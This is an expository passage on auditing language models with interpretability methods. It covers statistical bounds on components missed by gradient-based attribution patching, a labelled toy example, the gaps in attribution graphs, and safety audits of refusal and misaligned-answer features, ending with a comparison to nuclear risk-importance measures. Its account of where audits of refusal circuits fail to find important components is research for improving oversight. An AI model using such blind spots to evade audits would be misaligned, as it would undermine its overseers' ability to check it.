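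Suppose there are 1,000 leftover components, 2,000 subsets and a q of 3%, so a typical component appears in 60 of the subsets. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the denominator of t is 0.013. Even if none of the components does anything, chance will make the largest d about 0.045. At 99% confidence, the bound is 0.045 + 2.39 × 0.013, or about 0.076. With four times as many subsets, the bound falls to about 0.038.

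Kramár and colleagues tried this on Pythia-12B. On one pair of prompts, AtP* had missed a sizeable component, and the bound fell to that component's true effect fairly early. On a set of many prompts, where AtP* had missed no large component, the bound kept falling as they drew more subsets. The test is especially useful for sets of prompts because each subset can use a different pair. On this set, it took much less compute than measuring all 1,024 shortlisted components on every pair.

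The most doubtful of the bound's assumptions is that effects are additive. If components interact in pairs, Kramár and colleagues show that d is off by q times the sum of the component's interactions with the others. Suppose two components are redundant, so that removing either one changes nothing but removing both lowers the metric by 1. With a q of 3%, they seldom appear in the same subset, so d is only −0.03 for each. The audit would report no large miss because this is well below the bound of 0.076, even though the pair decides the output.

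The bound still holds here because it covers only the effects of single components. The same test would catch this pair if it restored random subsets in the reference run. Either component alone restores the behaviour, so d would be 0.97.

Welch's test also assumes that the recorded changes are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to be true. They suggest a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, as an alternative that is more reliable but takes more compute.

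The bound also applies only to a component's average signed effect. A component that raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero and passes the test. The result covers only the kinds of prompt that the auditor included.

### Four components in a worked audit

This example uses invented components to show what each step adds. A model completes the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". The reference prompt replaces the Colosseum with the Louvre. The metric, the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris", is 7.6 on the clean prompt and −5.3 on the reference prompt.

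- K is a key that holds a head's attention on the landmark. It contributes 6 × σ(score), and the score is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the reference prompt.
- H is one of two heads that copy the same fact. The pair contributes 4 if either head works.
- S contributes 0.1 directly and also holds open a sigmoid gate worth 3. The gate's score is 12 on the clean prompt and −12 on the reference prompt.
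- T contributes 0.5 by slightly favouring Italian words.

The rest of the network contributes −6 on both prompts.

| Component | Estimate in clean run | Estimate in reference run | Measured: removed alone | Measured: restored alone | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | −0.12 | +5.04 | −5.27 | +5.27 | Gradient in the reference run |
| H | 0 | +4.00 | 0 | +4.00 | Restoring it, or removing both heads (−4.00) |
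| S | −0.10 | +0.10 | −3.10 | +3.10 | Random subsets |
| T | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | Every step |

An ordinary screen in the clean run ranks T first, although T matters least to the answer. Using log probability as the metric would leave the order unchanged but make all the estimates about 2,000 times smaller.

The gradient in the reference run moves K and H to the top of the ranking. Exact removal confirms K but shows an effect of 0 for H, so an auditor who stopped there would discard H as a false positive. However, restoring H alone recovers 4 points, and removing both heads loses 4 points.

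S passes both gradient screens. Its direct contribution is small but steady, which keeps its reliability score at 0.05, far below the threshold of 0.3. The random subsets reveal its effect, because those that include S lower the metric by about 3.1 more than those that don't. The bound therefore can't fall below about 3, however many subsets the auditor draws, and the value of d shows that S is the reason.

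### What attribution graphs leave out

Researchers at Anthropic trace how a model reaches an answer with *attribution graphs*. They train a second network to replace the model's feed-forward layers. This network computes with features that are rarely active and that each respond to a recognisable concept. The graph for a prompt has a node for each active feature, and its connections measure how much each feature contributes to later ones.

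To keep these contributions linear, the original method treats attention weights as constants, so it assigns no contribution to queries and keys. Kamath and colleagues note that the resulting graph for the sentence about Aunt Sally connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter B in the list of options.

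Their remedy is to explain the attention score itself. The score is the product of a query and a key, each of which is approximately a sum of features. Multiplying out the sums gives a contribution for every pairing of a feature at the query position with a feature at the key position. Because this calculation stops before the softmax, the contributions don't shrink when the head puts nearly all its attention on one position.

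In the multiple-choice example, the important heads responded to features that mark a correct answer. Weakening those features on the right option and strengthening them on a wrong one changed the model's answer accordingly.

A position's attention weight depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. A position with a score of 6 gets 99.8% of the weight if the only other position has a score of 0, but 12% if the other has a score of 8. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they still have to look through these by hand to find out why a head ignored the alternatives.

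The extended graphs use features of the residual stream, so their connections through feed-forward layers are no longer linear and rely on gradients. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the results may therefore be very specific to one prompt.

A graph that shows only active features has another gap, because a reliable behaviour can depend on a feature staying inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are inactive, so the graph has no nodes for them and omits the suppression that allowed the answer. Researchers found this suppression by comparing familiar names with an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and including features that were active on either prompt. In activation patching, a well-chosen reference prompt also reveals such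 suppression.

### Evidence from safety work

Published audits of safety behaviours use both gradients and interventions, but they provide little information about what a gradient screen misses. In its search for the causes of misaligned answers, described in the first section, OpenAI tested only the hundred latents with the most distinctive estimates. It also had both misaligned and acceptable answers to compare, which made the task easier than auditing a behaviour that hardly ever varies.

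Work on refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku found that general features for harmful requests receive input from many features for specific kinds of harm. If a request matches several kinds, removing the feature for one might change nothing, so single removals could understate the role of each. Attribution graphs don't always trace a refusal back to these specific features. For one disguised request to write malware, the auxiliary network failed to represent most of what the model computed on the disguised words, so researchers could see that features related to refusal were active later but couldn't trace what had activated them.

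Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows why an audit needs interventions as well as descriptions. When Claude models answer the question "What is the color of grass?", two of the active features look alike because both respond to text about green and favour words for green. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect.

The feature that had no effect on one prompt does affect the answer to another. It connects to features for writing colours as computer codes, and when the researchers asked the model for the code for green, inhibiting the feature changed the answer to the code for blue. A removal effect of zero on one prompt would therefore have been a poor reason to dismiss it.

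The researchers built ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature would change the answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group, and scored it on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. It scored 0.446 when given the text that activated each feature and the words the feature made more likely. Adding the later features that each one connects to improved the score to 0.355, which is still far from good enough to replace an intervention.

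In a safety audit of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic tested several similar features that might be involved in a kind of misconduct the model generally refuses. Only one affected the behaviour when the researchers changed its strength, and its connections had already suggested that it would. This result helps auditors decide what to monitor, but it doesn't identify the components that normally produce the refusal, because strengthening a feature is a different test from removing one that is already active. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

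None of this work compares gradient estimates with exact effects for a refusal that the model gives with near certainty, so we don't yet know how many important components a gradient-based audit of such a refusal would miss.

### How nuclear engineers rank reliable parts

Engineers who assess nuclear plants also have to rank parts that almost never fail. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US nuclear regulator, reviewed their methods in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). Two measures were in common use:

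- *Fussell–Vesely importance* is the share of the present risk that comes from combinations of failures that include the part, as PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure* defines it.
- *Risk achievement worth* is the risk if the part were certain to fail, divided by the present risk.

Suppose a safety system has a 0.001 chance of failing when the plant needs it. It fails if a certain valve fails, which has a one-in-a-million chance, or if a pump and its backup both fail, with chances of 0.01 and 0.05. Other causes make up the rest of the 0.001.

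| Part | Share of present risk | Increase in risk if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Valve | 0.1% | 1,000 times |
| Pump | 50% | 50 times |

The valve is so reliable that it accounts for almost none of the present risk, but losing it would be far worse than losing the pump. The committee describes one scheme that gives a part high priority if its share of the risk is above 10%, if its failure would multiply the risk by more than 100, or if its share is above 0.5% and its failure would more than double the risk. The pump qualifies because of its share, and the valve because of the effect of its failure. An audit of a language model could likewise report both a component's local sensitivity and the effect of losing it.

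The comparison has limits. The valve's small share of the risk is correct but measures something different, whereas a near-zero linear estimate of a large patch effect is wrong. Engineers also have a derivative-based measure, *Birnbaum importance*, that works well for reliable parts. It is the rate at which the system's risk rises with a part's chance of failure. It is about 1 for the valve and 0.05 for the pump, so it ranks the valve first. If parts fail independently, the derivative is exact over the whole range because the risk is linear in each part's chance of failure, but a language model's metric isn't guaranteed to be linear.

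Backups also affect measured importance differently in the two fields. The pump's failure multiplies the risk by 50 even though it has a backup, because the calculation includes the chance that the backup fails too. In a neural network running on a fixed prompt, the backup works every time, so removing the first component may have no effect. Removing components in random groups sometimes removes the backup as well, much as the engineers' calculation allows for a second failure.

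Even so, the committee warned that a group of parts can matter even when no single part in it does. It also noted that leaving fires or shutdown periods out of the risk model distorts the rankings, much as a narrow set of prompts would distort an audit. The thresholds varied between applications, and nobody knew how they related to the overall risk. Some plants had stopped using importance measures and instead looked for sets of working parts that are enough to keep the plant safe, which resembles restoring components in the reference run. The committee thought this approach might have advantages, and advised showing the results of several methods to the experts who classify the parts.
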